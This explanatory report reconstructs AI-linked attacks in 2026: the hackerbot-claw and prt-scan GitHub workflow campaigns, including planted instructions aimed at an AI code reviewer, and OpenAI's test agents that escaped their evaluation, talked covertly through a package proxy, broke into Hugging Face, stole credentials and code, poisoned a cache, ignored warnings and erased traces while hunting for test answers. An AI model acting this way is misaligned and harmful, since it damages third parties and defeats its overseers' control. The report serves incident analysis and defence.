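Once attackers can run code on a machine, they look for tokens there. Build machines and developers' laptops often hold several because programs need them to work. A simple program can copy these tokens and wait for more to appear, without any AI. In one case in the spring campaign on GitHub, the attacker's code at first found only a GitHub token, but it kept checking and captured an Amazon cloud key that a later test loaded. An AI agent is more useful for deciding which tokens matter and for recognising passwords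 that don't look like tokens, such as one in an ordinary note.

Moving to other machines has traditionally taken the most skill, because an intruder has to learn an unfamiliar network, find what each stolen token opens and try another route whenever one fails. Few of the banned accounts that Guru and colleagues studied had used Claude for this. But OpenAI's agents took under 13 hours to go from running code in one container (an isolated compartment on a server) to having administrative access across several of Hugging Face's clusters (groups of machines managed together).

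This is strong evidence that agents can do it. OpenAI reconstructed the events from its own records, and Hugging Face had already replaced two of the stolen credentials that OpenAI found. But OpenAI had turned off many safeguards for the test, and an unreleased model carried out most of the intrusion, so the case doesn't show what an ordinary customer could do with a public model. It also doesn't show how long a skilled human team would have taken.

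The usual defence is to give each machine access only to what it needs. One agent stole temporary credentials from a Hugging Face machine and used them to read information about that machine. It also tried to access the cluster's secrets but was denied.

### Altering files and spreading to new victims

An attacker with the right token can publish a new version of Mira's package in minutes, with or without AI. The spring attacker released malicious versions of at least two npm packages that shared a maintainer. OpenAI's agents wrote a change to one of Hugging Face's private code projects and opened a draft pull request, but the change was never merged and did not reach users.

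An attacker can also tamper with a cached copy of a package instead of the original. Many companies keep local copies of packages in a cache so that their computers don't have to download them from the internet each time. A computer requests a package by name and accepts whatever file the cache returns. If the cache has a flaw in how it interprets requests, an attacker may be able to make it fetch a malicious file and store it under a trusted file's name. Everyone who requests the trusted file then gets the malicious one.

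OpenAI reports that its agents swapped a false file into a cache inside its own research network, using a zero-day in the cache software. The swap worked, but OpenAI found no sign that anything downloaded or ran the file. An update from the software's maker fixes the flaw. Requesting files by a cryptographic fingerprint, a short code calculated from a file's contents, gives broader protection because a substituted file has a different fingerprint. Finding a new flaw of this kind used to take a specialist, so the agents contributed specialist skill here.

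Spreading to new victims depends mostly on stolen tokens and on how many people use the affected software. SANS describes a campaign by the group TeamPCP that also began with the risky GitHub trigger. By late March 2026, the group was reportedly working through about 300 gigabytes of compressed stolen credentials, and the security company Mandiant estimated that the theft had affected more than 1,000 companies' online software environments. Mandiant's estimate shows how far stolen credentials can take an attacker, but it doesn't measure AI's share. The large backlog suggests that AI could matter here, because an agent could sort stolen credentials and try them much faster than a person, before their owners cancel them.

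### Taking data out

Finally, the attacker has to copy the stolen data somewhere without attracting attention. Most networks allow traffic to popular websites, so a theft through one of them can look like ordinary work. OpenAI's agents moved some of Hugging Face's private data through public datasets on Hugging Face. They also downloaded four private code repositories.

Companies can limit which outside sites their machines may contact and watch for unusual amounts of outgoing data. Neither measure helps much when the data goes to a site the machines need every day. Copying files takes little skill, so an AI agent saves the attacker little work. It can help more with choosing what to take, since a person might need days to read through an unfamiliar company's files.

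### What AI has done at each step

The table covers real attacks except where it mentions tests. Most of the strong evidence comes from one incident.

| Step | What AI has been shown to do | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Finding targets | Adapt an attack to hundreds of different projects | Moderate. Wiz inferred the use of AI from the attacker's code and pace |
| Getting in | Find leaked tokens, check what they allow and use them | Strong, from OpenAI's records, which partly match Hugging Face's |
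| Running code | Make a platform's servers run commands through dataset files; install untrusted packages on a developer's behalf | Strong for the dataset files, from one incident; strong for the packages, but only in tests |
| Collecting tokens | Gather credentials from many machines and share them with other agents | Strong, from one incident |
| Moving to other machines | Go from one container to administrative access across several clusters in under 13 hours | Strong, from one incident, with no human team for comparison |
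| Altering or publishing | Replace a trusted file in a cache; change a private code project | Strong that it happened, but neither change is known to have reached a user |
| Spreading onward | Little that can clearly be credited to AI | Weak. The TeamPCP figures show the reach of stolen credentials |
| Taking data out | Copy private code and data through ordinary websites | Strong, from one incident, though the step needs little skill |

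## How did automated bots attack open-source projects on GitHub in 2026?

On 20 February 2026, someone opened a GitHub account called hackerbot-claw. Its profile described it as an "autonomous security research agent powered by claude-opus-4-5" and included a request for cryptocurrency donations. Within ten days it had attacked the build workflows of at least seven open-source projects. A second campaign, prt-scan, followed in March and April. Most of the attacks exploited workflows that run a stranger's code with the project's permissions.

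### The hackerbot-claw campaign

Sharma wrote the main account, *hackerbot-claw* (2026), while the attacks were still going on. He co-founded StepSecurity, which sells protection for build workflows, but much of his evidence comes from public build logs. According to the bot's profile, it worked from an index of 9 classes of weakness, with 47 smaller patterns, and tested each weakness it found. SC Media's *AI bot facilitates sweeping GitHub repository compromise* reports its claim to have scanned about 47,391 repositories. The attacks were few and close together. BoostSecurity's *MegaGame10418* dates them from 05:12 UTC on 27 February to 18:32 the next day, about 37 hours, though Sharma puts a last attempt on 2 March.

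The bot tried to run almost the same malicious script each time but used five techniques to get a workflow to start it. At awesome-go, a popular list of packages for the Go programming language, and Trivy, Aqua Security's scanner for known security flaws, it changed a file that the workflow ran automatically for every pull request. At akri, a Cloud Native Computing Foundation project, it changed a script and then posted a comment that started the workflow, which didn't check who was commenting. At a Microsoft project and RustPython, a Python interpreter, it proposed trivial changes and put the attack in the name of the branch, the separate line of work that held the change. At a Datadog project, it put the attack in the names of new files. At a project called ambient-code, it planted text for an AI code reviewer.

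| Project | Evidence | Did the bot's code run? |
|---|---|---|
| awesome-go | Build logs; the bot also sent a token to an outside server | Yes |
| akri | Build log | Yes |
| Trivy | Build log | Yes |
| Microsoft's ai-discovery-agent | A step that should take milliseconds took 2 minutes 38 seconds | Probably |
| Datadog's datadog-iac-scanner | An error followed by a pause of about 2.5 minutes; emergency fixes within nine hours | Probably |
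| RustPython | Build log with a decoding error | A fragment ran, but not the script |
| ambient-code's platform | The AI reviewer's own record | No |

Published counts of successful attacks differ widely. Sharma's post gives "at least 4", five and "at least 6" in different places, probably because he kept updating it. InfoQ's *AI-Powered Bot Compromises GitHub Actions Workflows Across Microsoft, DataDog, and CNCF Projects* gives five of seven but counts RustPython, where the script never ran. Wiz calls all seven attacks successful. The project-by-project evidence supports three confirmed successes and two probable ones, so five of seven is a fair total, though not for the reason InfoQ gives.

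The bot's real success rate was probably lower. BoostSecurity lists a second Datadog repository among the targets, and *When an AI agent came knocking* (2026), sysdesign-wiki's summary of the campaign, counts 16 pull requests, 2 issues (bug reports or similar posts) and 8 comments across nine repositories. Researchers also had more reason to write about the attacks that worked.

### The stolen token at awesome-go

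The awesome-go project is one of the most popular on GitHub, with more than 140,000 stars, or user bookmarks. Its workflow checked the quality of each submission by running a small program from the submitter's own copy of the project. The bot sent six pull requests over 18 hours. The first four failed because the workflow couldn't fetch the bot's code. The code in the fifth and sixth ran, and the sixth sent the workflow's GitHub token to a server the attacker controlled.

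That token could change the project's files and merge pull requests, so the attacker could have used it to show many Go developers a link to a malicious package. Sharma reports that the repository remained intact. The token expired when the job ended, which left the attacker little time. Genkin (2026), in *hackerbot-claw Operation Review*, points out that the stolen token would have been useless if the project had given the workflow read-only access, which is all a quality check needs.

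### The takeover of Trivy

Many companies run Trivy inside their own build workflows, so a tampered version could reach their access tokens too. On 28 February at 03:28 UTC, a pull request from hackerbot-claw made Trivy's workflow run the bot's code. Nineteen minutes later, someone used a stolen personal access token to write a joking message on the project's front page, claiming that the token was now revoked and telling the maintainers "You're safe now".

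According to an Aqua Security disclosure that Sharma cites, the attacker made Trivy's repository private, renamed it, put an empty one in its place and deleted every release from version 0.27.0 to 0.69.1. InfoQ counts 178 deleted releases, while Hackread's *AI Bot Hackerbot-Claw Targets Microsoft, DataDog and CNCF GitHub Repos* gives 97. The attacker also published a suspicious version of Trivy's extension for code editors. The blogger Robert reports that this version contained planted text aimed at the AI assistants on developers' machines and was available for about 34 hours.

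The damage was much greater than at awesome-go because the token was a personal access token, which doesn't expire when the job ends, and because it apparently worked across Aqua's whole GitHub organisation. Proulx (2026) found in *20 Days Later* that at least 33 workflows there used it. BoostSecurity's scanner had flagged Trivy's unsafe workflow on 29 November 2025, three months before anyone attacked it.

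Researchers disagree about whether hackerbot-claw stole that token. Another account, MegaGame10418, had attacked the same workflow shortly after midnight on 27 February, about five hours before the bot's first recorded attack. BoostSecurity recovered MegaGame10418's script, which was written to copy secrets from the build machine's memory, and thinks the script most likely captured the token within nine minutes. A Trivy maintainer wrote at the time that the two accounts were "likely the same attacker". Proulx adds that the stolen token was used to create branches named with the same robot and lobster emojis that hackerbot-claw used.

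ramimac (2026), in *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign*, a site run by the Wiz researcher Rami McCarthy, marks the claim that hackerbot-claw compromised Trivy as false. It quotes Aqua's later post-mortem, which found that the bot's software and behaviour differed from those in the other events Aqua examined. That is good evidence that different tools were involved, but one person can use two tools. The emoji names are also weak evidence, since anyone could copy them. The bot did run code in Trivy's workflow, but the first theft was probably MegaGame10418's, and whether the same person controlled both accounts remains open.

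### Did later attacks on Trivy start here?

On 19 March 2026, attackers published a malicious version of the Trivy scanner. They also redirected 76 of the 77 version labels of trivy-action, the component that runs Trivy inside GitHub workflows, to code that stole credentials. According to Proulx, over 10,000 workflows refer to this component. The malicious code ran before the real scan, so users saw the results they expected.

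Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) traces this attack to the theft in late February. Aqua replaced its credentials on 1 March but missed some, which the attackers used to keep their access. Containment failed again on 22 March, when the attackers published two more malicious versions and made some of Aqua's internal repositories public.

Proulx first wrote that Aqua never replaced the main token. He corrected this after another researcher, Adnan Khan, noticed that scheduled jobs depending on the token had begun to fail on 28 February, as they would after a replacement. The day after the March attack, it was therefore still unclear how the attackers had got back in. According to the security advisory quoted in Mondoo's *CVE-2026-33634*, Aqua didn't cancel all its credentials at the same moment, so an attacker with one that still worked may have been able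 to copy the new ones as they came into use.

The March attack therefore did start with the February theft, but its link to hackerbot-claw depends on whether the bot's operator stole the token. Aqua attributes the March attack to the criminal group TeamPCP because the malware carried the group's name and resembled its earlier tools, but says the name could be a false flag. According to ramimac, two alleged members of the group were arrested in August 2026. Neither Aqua nor Proulx reports any sign of AI in the March attack, so its victims shouldn't be counted as victims of an AI agent.

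### The AI reviewer that refused

The ambient-code project used Claude Code to review pull requests, and the agent read a file of project instructions before each review. The bot sent a pull request that replaced the file's contents with instructions to add a message to the project's front page, save the change to the project and post a false approval. A second pull request disguised similar instructions as ordinary review guidelines.

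The reviewer, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, refused both times and warned the maintainers not to merge the changes. The second review took 89 seconds and cost $0.39. Sharma calls the refusal the only defence that worked against the campaign, but the project had also limited the reviewer to reading pull requests and issues and posting comments, so it couldn't have changed any files even if it had been fooled. It could still have posted the false approval, which might have persuaded a busy maintainer to accept the change.

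The project's workflow also made the attack easier, because it let any GitHub user start a review and loaded the instructions from that user's copy of the project instead of the original. Other attackers have hijacked AI assistants with planted text, so two refusals by one model don't make such a setup safe.

Datadog faced similar attacks. Its AI reviewer caught an earlier one that used a file name. The bot also planted text in issues for an AI workflow to read, according to Datadog Security Labs' *TeamPCP hitting supply chains, AI agents leveling up*. An AI reviewer is useful to Datadog because the company receives nearly 10,000 pull requests a week, most of which no security specialist could read closely, according to Hamsen, Serrania and Tafani-Dereeper in *When an AI agent came knocking*.

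### Was hackerbot-claw really autonomous?

Genkin calls the bot "fully autonomous" and says it didn't need a person to run each attack. *Hackerbot-Claw* (Cohen, 2026) describes this as the first publicly documented case of an AI agent attacking live open-source infrastructure from start to finish on natural-language instructions. BoostSecurity identifies the agent program as OpenClaw.

The strongest evidence for this view is that the bot changed its approach at awesome-go until the attack worked, and found a method that suited each project's workflow. A simple scanner doesn't do this, but a skilled person does, and one person could easily open 16 pull requests in a few days. Some of the variety in methods also came from the index of known weaknesses, which gave whoever used it a list of what to look for.

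Much of the remaining evidence comes from the bot's own profile, which claimed that the bot was autonomous. The profile also had a scoreboard that updated itself after each run and listed five successful sessions. The reporting was clearly automated, but that doesn't settle who chose the targets or wrote the attacks. The published analyses rely on GitHub's records and on this profile. If the bot really used Claude, Anthropic's logs could show how often a person stepped in. Without those logs, the campaign fits the level "plans" on the scale of autonomy, because the AI probably chose its own steps but only the attacker's word supports the claim that it chose its targets.

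Genkin also thinks that a penetration tester, someone who tests security for a living, was likely running the campaign to try out a tool. The bot's behaviour partly supports this. It announced itself, published its results and called its attacks research, none of which helps a thief. But professional testers get permission first, and nobody has reported that any of these projects gave it. The bot also sent a working token to an outside server, when a harmless message in the build log would have shown that the attack worked.

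The likely motive behind hackerbot-claw depends heavily on who took over Trivy, deleted years of its releases and published a tampered extension. If the bot's operator did this, it's hard to call the campaign a test. If another attacker did, the campaign looks much more like a reckless experiment. GitHub suspended the hackerbot-claw account by 2 March, and public reports don't identify its operator.

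### The prt-scan campaign

The second campaign, prt-scan, was the wave of tailored pull requests that Wiz attributed to a single attacker. The security researcher Charlie Eriksen reported it on 2 April 2026. Wiz then traced the attacker back to 11 March through six accounts that used related email addresses, the same pull request title and the same pattern of branch names, which gave the campaign its name.

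The first two accounts sent 57 pull requests between 11 and 16 March, mostly with plain scripts. After a break of nearly two weeks, a third sent 11 in 37 minutes. The last account sent its first malicious request two minutes after being created and went on to send most of the campaign's total. Losing an account did little to hinder the attacker, since a new one could take over within hours.

Up to about 45 of the more than 450 attempts that Wiz analysed may have succeeded. Most of these break-ins exposed only temporary GitHub tokens, but a few gave the attacker longer-lived credentials, including tokens for the web-hosting services Cloudflare and Netlify. The two npm packages had 106 malicious versions between them. These probably reached few users, because they were numbered as test builds, which ordinary updates normally skip.

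Wiz counts the pace, the tailoring and code that followed each project's conventions as signs of AI. The pace is the weakest sign, because an ordinary script could manage either the roughly seven requests an hour that Wiz cites over 22 hours or the roughly 18 an hour implied by its own total of 475 in 26 hours. The tailored code is better evidence, especially as it appeared in April after weeks of cruder scripts. Some of the mistakes also suggest AI, such as an oddly named file in one pull request, `pip.py`, which Wiz describes as a hallucination.

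There is less evidence that an AI ran the campaign. The pull requests were sent with a common Python web library, and their title and description never changed, as one would expect from a script that uses a language model to write the part that differs between projects. The breaks between waves and the improved methods after them also suggest that a person reworked and restarted the tool. Wiz describes the tooling as agentic, but its evidence doesn't rule out a simpler arrangement in which the AI only carried out steps a person had chosen.

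## How did OpenAI's test agents break into Hugging Face?

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability got onto the internet, broke into Hugging Face and spent about two and a half days inside. They took control of servers, read private data and downloaded source code. A week after the intrusion ended, OpenAI learned that its agents were responsible.

The evidence is much better than for the GitHub campaigns because OpenAI and Hugging Face have both published detailed accounts. OpenAI drew on its agents' records for its technical report. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, published on 27 July 2026, reconstructs the attack from the company's logs and from logs on an outside machine that the agents used as a base.

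The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. Hugging Face notes that ExploitGym's maintainers had no part in OpenAI's test (quoted in Schneier, 2026, *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*). An unreleased internal research model carried out most of the intrusion, which also involved GPT-5.6 Sol, a model OpenAI sells. OpenAI and Hugging Face both believe the agents were looking for the test's answers.

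### Warning signs from May to July

OpenAI's agents installed software through a package proxy, a cache inside the company's research network that ran JFrog's Artifactory program. On 12 May, an agent in training left a note in the proxy asking other agents to upload a file it needed. Others found the note and began leaving their own, and the proxy gradually became an unofficial message board.

By 26 May, agents had also reached the internet, and around that time an OpenAI team noticed both the message board and the forbidden internet access. On 26 May, more than six weeks before the July intrusion, agents used Hugging Face tokens that their owners had accidentally made public to create a repository and a small application on the site. OpenAI has no evidence that the two events were connected.

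Stronger signs followed on 26 June, when agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator rights over the proxy. The next day, a monitoring tool flagged unusual scanning inside the network. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and saw that agents were using the proxy to exchange messages and reach other machines, but the staff on call advised that the run didn't need to stop. The run continued for another week, until the agents' activity knocked out the proxy late on 4 July.

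During the repair, responders found an administrator account that the agents had created. They took the proxy offline, cancelled the agents' credentials, built a replacement proxy and reported the flaw to JFrog. Cyber tests resumed on 7 July.

According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't know about the message board or understand why it mattered. But the responders of 27 June had seen it, so at least part of the problem was that the warning didn't reach those leaders. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some of these signals could have led to an earlier response.

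### 8 to 10 July: an outside base and 14 leaked tokens

On 8 July, agents in a cyber test got online again through flaws in the package proxy. OpenAI had just started a new round of ExploitGym tests with tens of thousands of agents. Some of them guessed that Hugging Face might host material related to their tasks and began looking for it there.

On 9 July, the agents found a web application that a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, had left open to the public. It belonged to CyberGym, another set of security tests, and ran code that people submitted. The agents first ran their own code there at 08:30 UTC and had full control of the application's container by the evening. They then used it as a base and routed traffic through it. Modal says its "platform and isolation were not compromised in any way", and OpenAI agrees that the agents stayed inside this one customer's container.

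OpenAI's report describes the application inconsistently. The main text says that anyone could use the application without logging in, but the table of events lists an access key that the agents shared that morning. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), a summary of OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference, describes a weak key. In either case, the customer had left the application easy to access.

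The agents also found a leaked password or token for an account on a service that stores software files, which OpenAI calls only "Organization 1". They used this account to store tools, stolen credentials and other data.

On the morning of 10 July, one agent found the 14 Hugging Face tokens in a public dataset and posted them on the message board, where agents working on other tasks could pick them up.

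### 11 July: a dataset that made the server reveal its own files

The user tokens gave the agents no access to Hugging Face's internal systems, so they turned to the platform's dataset-loading software. At 04:35 UTC on 11 July, an agent uploaded a dataset that referred to one of the server's files. Three minutes later, the server returned its settings, including credentials for Hugging Face's production systems, which run the live service. Less than half an hour later, the credentials were on the message board, and agents in separate tests used the same method.

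So far the agents could read files on the server but couldn't run commands there. During the day, one agent found another flaw that made the server return a small part of its memory. Another confirmed, without running a command, that the server would treat part of a dataset's description as code. At 16:07, an agent used that weakness to run the first known command on a Hugging Face machine. Going from reading files to running code took about eleven and a half hours.

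The agents then installed a small control program on more of the machines that process datasets, known as production workers, and sent it instructions through a public dataset on Hugging Face. By the end, they had run code on 41 production workers. A GPT-5.6 agent was the attacker on at least one of them.

### From one machine to several clusters

The workers held credentials for other systems, which the agents collected on the evening of 11 July. The agents found a private key for Hugging Face's code repositories at 19:32 and a key for its virtual private network (VPN) at 20:18. By 21:06 they had checked that a token for its internal messaging platform worked. One agent escaped its container and took full control of the host machine.

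Shortly before midnight, the agent leading the attack read a credential for the tool that manages access to Hugging Face's clusters. The tool listed about 54 places it could connect to. Early on 12 July, agents created new containers in two other clusters, and at least one container had access to the files of the machine it ran on.

OpenAI's figure of under 13 hours covers the time from the first command to this point, which the agents therefore reached at around 05:00 UTC on 12 July. OpenAI's report gives differing descriptions of how much control they had by then. One passage says they had "administrative and host-level access" across several clusters. The summary describes only administrator-level access to one cluster and a highly privileged container in another, and the report elsewhere describes the access to the first as a read-only inventory. SC Media's *Dead drops in public* makes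 the broadest claim, that the agents became administrators of several clusters. The firmest conclusion is that they could list resources in one cluster and start privileged software in another.

### 12 and 13 July: private data and source code

On 12 July the agents copied private data out of Hugging Face, including a 16 MB CyberGym archive, which they encrypted, split into five parts and uploaded to a public dataset. They also downloaded a 731 MB CyberGym file from a user's account, using a credential they had forged with stolen Hugging Face keys. That afternoon they collected more credentials from workers in four cloud regions, including passwords for production databases and dozens of keys for outside companies' services.

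Late that evening, the agents connected their base at Modal to Hugging Face's VPN. This got them past the network protections around its code, and shortly after midnight they downloaded four private repositories. Anyone with a copy of the code can search it for more flaws, so the theft could still matter after Hugging Face has replaced every stolen credential.

On 13 July the agents changed the code in one private repository and opened a draft pull request. The change started the project's build workflow, which contacted an outside address, showing that the agents' code had run. The request closed without a merge. This is the closest the agents are known to have come to a supply-chain attack on Hugging Face's users. OpenAI doesn't say whether a reviewer, a missing permission or the agents themselves prevented the merge, so it is hard to tell how close they came.

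### The scale of the intrusion

Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 attacker actions and sorted them into some 6,280 groups. The actions run from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 on 13 July, almost 108 hours, and average about 160 an hour. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* breaks the total down by day. The hourly rates below account for the shorter first and last days.

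| Day | Recovered actions | Per hour | Main activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thursday 9 July | 3,779 | about 176 | Leaving the test environment and setting up control of the outside base |
| Friday 10 July | 1,135 | about 47 | Reconnaissance |
| Saturday 11 July | 7,677 | about 320 | Moving through clusters and networks |
| Sunday 12 July | 3,892 | about 162 | Exploring the internal network and code repositories |
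| Monday 13 July | 1,130 | about 79 | Copying data out, keeping access and cleaning up |

Nearly half of the recorded actions took place on the Saturday. The agents worked more slowly than an ordinary scanner, but a scanner repeats the same few requests, while the agents also read results and chose what to try next. Many of their actions led nowhere. Business Standard's *How OpenAI's rogue AI broke into Hugging Face* compares the agents to someone trying key after key. The total number of actions is a minimum because it covers only those Hugging Face could recover.

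METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, independently investigated the agents' behaviour without payment from OpenAI. According to Redwood Research, roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart were communicating with one another. Willison quotes METR's finding that they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that 700 of the agents later took part in the attack. If each of the 17,600 actions came from one of those 700, the average agent contributed about 25. Agents could therefore join and leave as their tests started and ended, while the credentials and techniques stayed on the message board for later agents.

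### What the agents took and what they left alone

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reports unauthorized access to "a limited set of internal datasets" and several credentials. The company found no sign that anyone had tampered with public models, datasets or Spaces, and checked that its container images and published packages were clean.

The agents added tools and stolen files to some public datasets, sometimes through accounts whose tokens they had found. Hugging Face's statement is therefore best read as covering only the material that other people download and rely on.

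Business Standard reports, from Hugging Face's timeline, that the only customer content the agents accessed was ExploitGym solutions in five datasets. OpenAI's later report adds the private CyberGym files, a small number of rows that a GPT-5.6 agent copied from a private dataset into a public one, and ten protected rows that another read from a dataset for evaluating models. Some of these may belong to the five datasets under another name, since the agents sought test material throughout, but neither company has published a list that would show whether they do.

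Other companies' customers were affected too. In an update on 28 July, OpenAI (2026) reported that its agents had used publicly exposed credentials to enter four accounts, each on a different outside service. The agents used one account to relay traffic and another to store data, and only read from the other two.

### The substituted container image

While some agents attacked Hugging Face, others tried a supply-chain attack inside OpenAI. They targeted a container image, a packaged copy of the software from which a container starts. The security tests used a CyberGym image that OpenAI's machines fetched through the package proxy.

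Starting on 9 July, an agent stored its own image in the Organization 1 account and used the zero-day in the cache software to swap it in under the trusted name. OpenAI had assigned the agent a container to break into. If that container had started or restarted from the false image, it would have run the agent's software automatically, and the agent could have completed the task without finding the intended weakness.

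The evidence that no workload downloaded or ran the false image comes from OpenAI's own records. Redwood says its investigation with METR did not cover the later compromise of OpenAI's infrastructure that the company described at Black Hat, so outside reviewers may not have checked it.

OpenAI's agents found flaws in Artifactory, a JFrog product. OpenAI ran its own copy, separate from the cloud service that JFrog sells, and reported the flaws. JFrog has released fixes, and Willison (2026) counts eight flaws credited to OpenAI in the notes for one version. Many companies use Artifactory to supply their build systems, so the flaws could have let an attacker replace software in real products. Companies that run their own copies need to install the update.

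### Detection and disclosure

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion through a combination of signals in a system that uses a language model to separate likely attacks from routine security alerts. The company wrote on Thursday 16 July that it had detected the attack "earlier this week", so the agents probably had most of the weekend before anyone responded. One of its fixes was to make sure that serious alerts reach a person within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that weekend alerts had been reaching people too slowly.

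Hugging Face removed the agents' access, closed the flaws in its dataset software, rebuilt the affected machines and began replacing credentials. It analyzed the logs with AI agents running on GLM-5.2, a model with public weights, after commercial models had refused the work. The company says the analysis took hours instead of the usual days. It reported the attack to law enforcement and advised users to replace their access tokens. It didn't yet know who was behind the attack or which model the attacker had used.

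OpenAI didn't know either. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

Meanwhile, agents in OpenAI's tests were still breaking into the company's own systems. On Sunday 19 July, agents running on a different unreleased model found key material that earlier agents had left in the proxy and used it to regain administrator access. Agents then took control of a cluster, and one set of stolen credentials gave them access to 956 secrets in OpenAI's cloud storage for passwords and keys. A monitoring tool raised an alert at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37.

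Investigators then found credentials for Hugging Face in the Organization 1 account's files. When OpenAI asked Hugging Face on 20 July to cancel them, Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them in response to its own break-in. Hugging Face's investigators had also found the same Organization 1 account and the name of OpenAI's proxy server. OpenAI concluded only then that its agents were probably responsible, and it announced this the next day.

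During the cleanup inside OpenAI on 20 July, responders deleted 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created and disabled 311 proxy storage areas that the agents had used for messages. OpenAI reported on 23 July that it had shut down all work with the internal research model and closely related models, but on 29 July it found another version still running.

### What other investigators found in public

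The agents stored so much of their work on public websites that outsiders could study it without help from either company. A threat-intelligence team found two of the agents' repositories on Hugging Face and published its analysis, *Dead drops in public*, in SC Media. The team catalogued 544 files and retrieved 510, uploaded between 17:01 UTC on 11 July and 01:38 on 12 July.

The repositories were public and contained working credentials. One was a temporary key for Hugging Face's cloud account. The agents published it two to three hours after it was created, and it stayed valid until shortly after midnight. Another was a database credential with no expiry date. A criminal who found the repositories during those hours could have used their contents to start a separate attack, though the report doesn't show that anyone did.

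The recovered files also show that the agents gathered far more than they needed to find test answers. They listed everything in a cloud account, searched stored copies of hard drives and tried to get into a database. In one case they changed a container image, and the team couldn't work out why. Hugging Face had verified on 16 July that its own images were clean, so the agents probably changed a working copy or made a change that didn't last, but the files don't confirm either explanation.

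The team argues that a human group would have spread the same work over weeks or months. That is plausible for attackers who want to stay hidden, but the team didn't measure it, and skilled attackers in a hurry might be much faster. The team also has an interest in showing what its monitoring can find. Its evidence is easier to trust than its comparison, because subscribers to VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, can examine the files Hugging Face sent there.

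A group of independent researchers, including Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research, published a wider study on 25 September. Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face* relies on public information and comes with a redacted dataset of the evidence. It reports that:

- agents ignored a warning from Hugging Face, which OpenAI's technical report doesn't mention;
- they searched Hugging Face's Slack, its internal messaging platform, for information about their test;
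- they uploaded container images with security flaws to Docker Hub, a public store for such images;
- they tried to build programs that solve CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep out bots, so that they could open new accounts;
- they tried to remove traces of their work.

The Slack searches make the messaging tokens in OpenAI's report look more serious. A valid token shows only that an agent could have read messages, but the study reports that agents searched them. The Docker Hub uploads may be the images OpenAI describes in its account of Organization 1, although OpenAI hasn't named the service.

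Not everything the agents did can be traced through public records, although *The Great Escape* (Fetterman, 2026), an analysis for Cisco's security research group Talos, calls their activity "fully traceable through public records". The alert of 27 June, the substituted image and the 956 secrets are known mainly because OpenAI disclosed them, and part of Hugging Face's reconstruction comes from private logs.

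### Where the accounts conflict

Early reports described a single agent at work over a weekend. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) repeated this description from Hugging Face's first statement, and the timeline of 27 July still referred to "an autonomous AI agent". Breached.company corrected its coverage on both points after the August reports. To Hugging Face, hundreds of agents using the same tools and shared credentials would have been hard to tell from one. The campaign lasted four and a half days from the first recorded action outside OpenAI, or about two and a half from the first successful attack on a Hugging Face server.

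Hugging Face's first statement also described two ways of running code on its machines. Elastic notes that the later timeline corrected this, because one of the two flaws only exposed files.

The most sensitive dispute was about when OpenAI noticed. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI agent goes rogue and hacks popular AI community* relays a Reuters report, based on people familiar with the matter, that it took about a week to identify OpenAI's agent as the attacker. According to Gridinsoft's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Hugging Face*, OpenAI told Reuters that the report contained "several inaccuracies" but didn't name them. In its first public statement, OpenAI said only that its security team had discovered the unusual activity internally.

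OpenAI's technical report now largely supports Reuters on this point. The agents entered Hugging Face's servers on 11 July, and OpenAI linked them to the breach nine days later. Its security team found the activity on OpenAI's network without outside help, as the first statement claimed, but needed Hugging Face's reply to understand what the agents had done elsewhere.

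## Why did those agents attack Hugging Face?

The agents were taking a test called *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026), which doesn't involve Hugging Face. Its 898 tasks are built from known flaws in real software, including 193 in the Linux kernel and 185 in Chrome's JavaScript engine. For each task, an agent receives the flawed program, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it, and has to write a working exploit, an attack that makes the program run the agent's own code. A separate machine runs the target program and holds a flag, a secret string that the agent should be able to read only if its exploit works. The agent submits the flag as proof.

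### Tasks with no solution

Some flaws let an attacker crash a program but not control it, and these are often hard to identify in advance. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, cite an estimate that 30–40% of ExploitGym's targets are impossible to exploit through the intended flaw. The test's developers didn't mean to include such tasks.

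OpenAI reviewed its results and found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22%. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on their message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one.

The two estimates don't quite agree, since 30% of 898 would already be 269 tasks. This may be because OpenAI accepted any correct flag, so a model that reached the flag through another flaw would still have "solved" an impossible task.

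The agent that started the main message board on 8 July had one of these tasks. It had to use a flaw whose output the rest of the program discarded, so the flaw couldn't lead to the flag. The agent worked this out after several hours and posted a request for ideas, which other agents soon found and answered.

Agents also had a lot of time to look for ways around the problem. Wang and colleagues stopped each attempt after two hours, but OpenAI wanted to measure the most its models could do and gave some agents enough budget to run for days.

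### The outside investigation

Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt is Redwood Research's chief scientist. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits between late July and mid-August, and published their findings on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's technical report.

They worked from a copy of the message board, which held more than 70,000 messages and files, and from about 1,300 transcripts. Each transcript recorded one agent's actions and its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. The internal research model ran about 95% of the agents involved in the attack, and GPT-5.6 Sol ran the rest.

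The investigators also checked how much of the agents' activity on the board was missing from their transcripts. They picked 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the point where an agent wrote each one. They found it for 93 messages and could link six more to an agent in the set. From this they estimated that they had a little over 90% of the activity. A similar check on the roughly 285 transcripts they had during their second visit had given only about 30%, and OpenAI then supplied the larger set.

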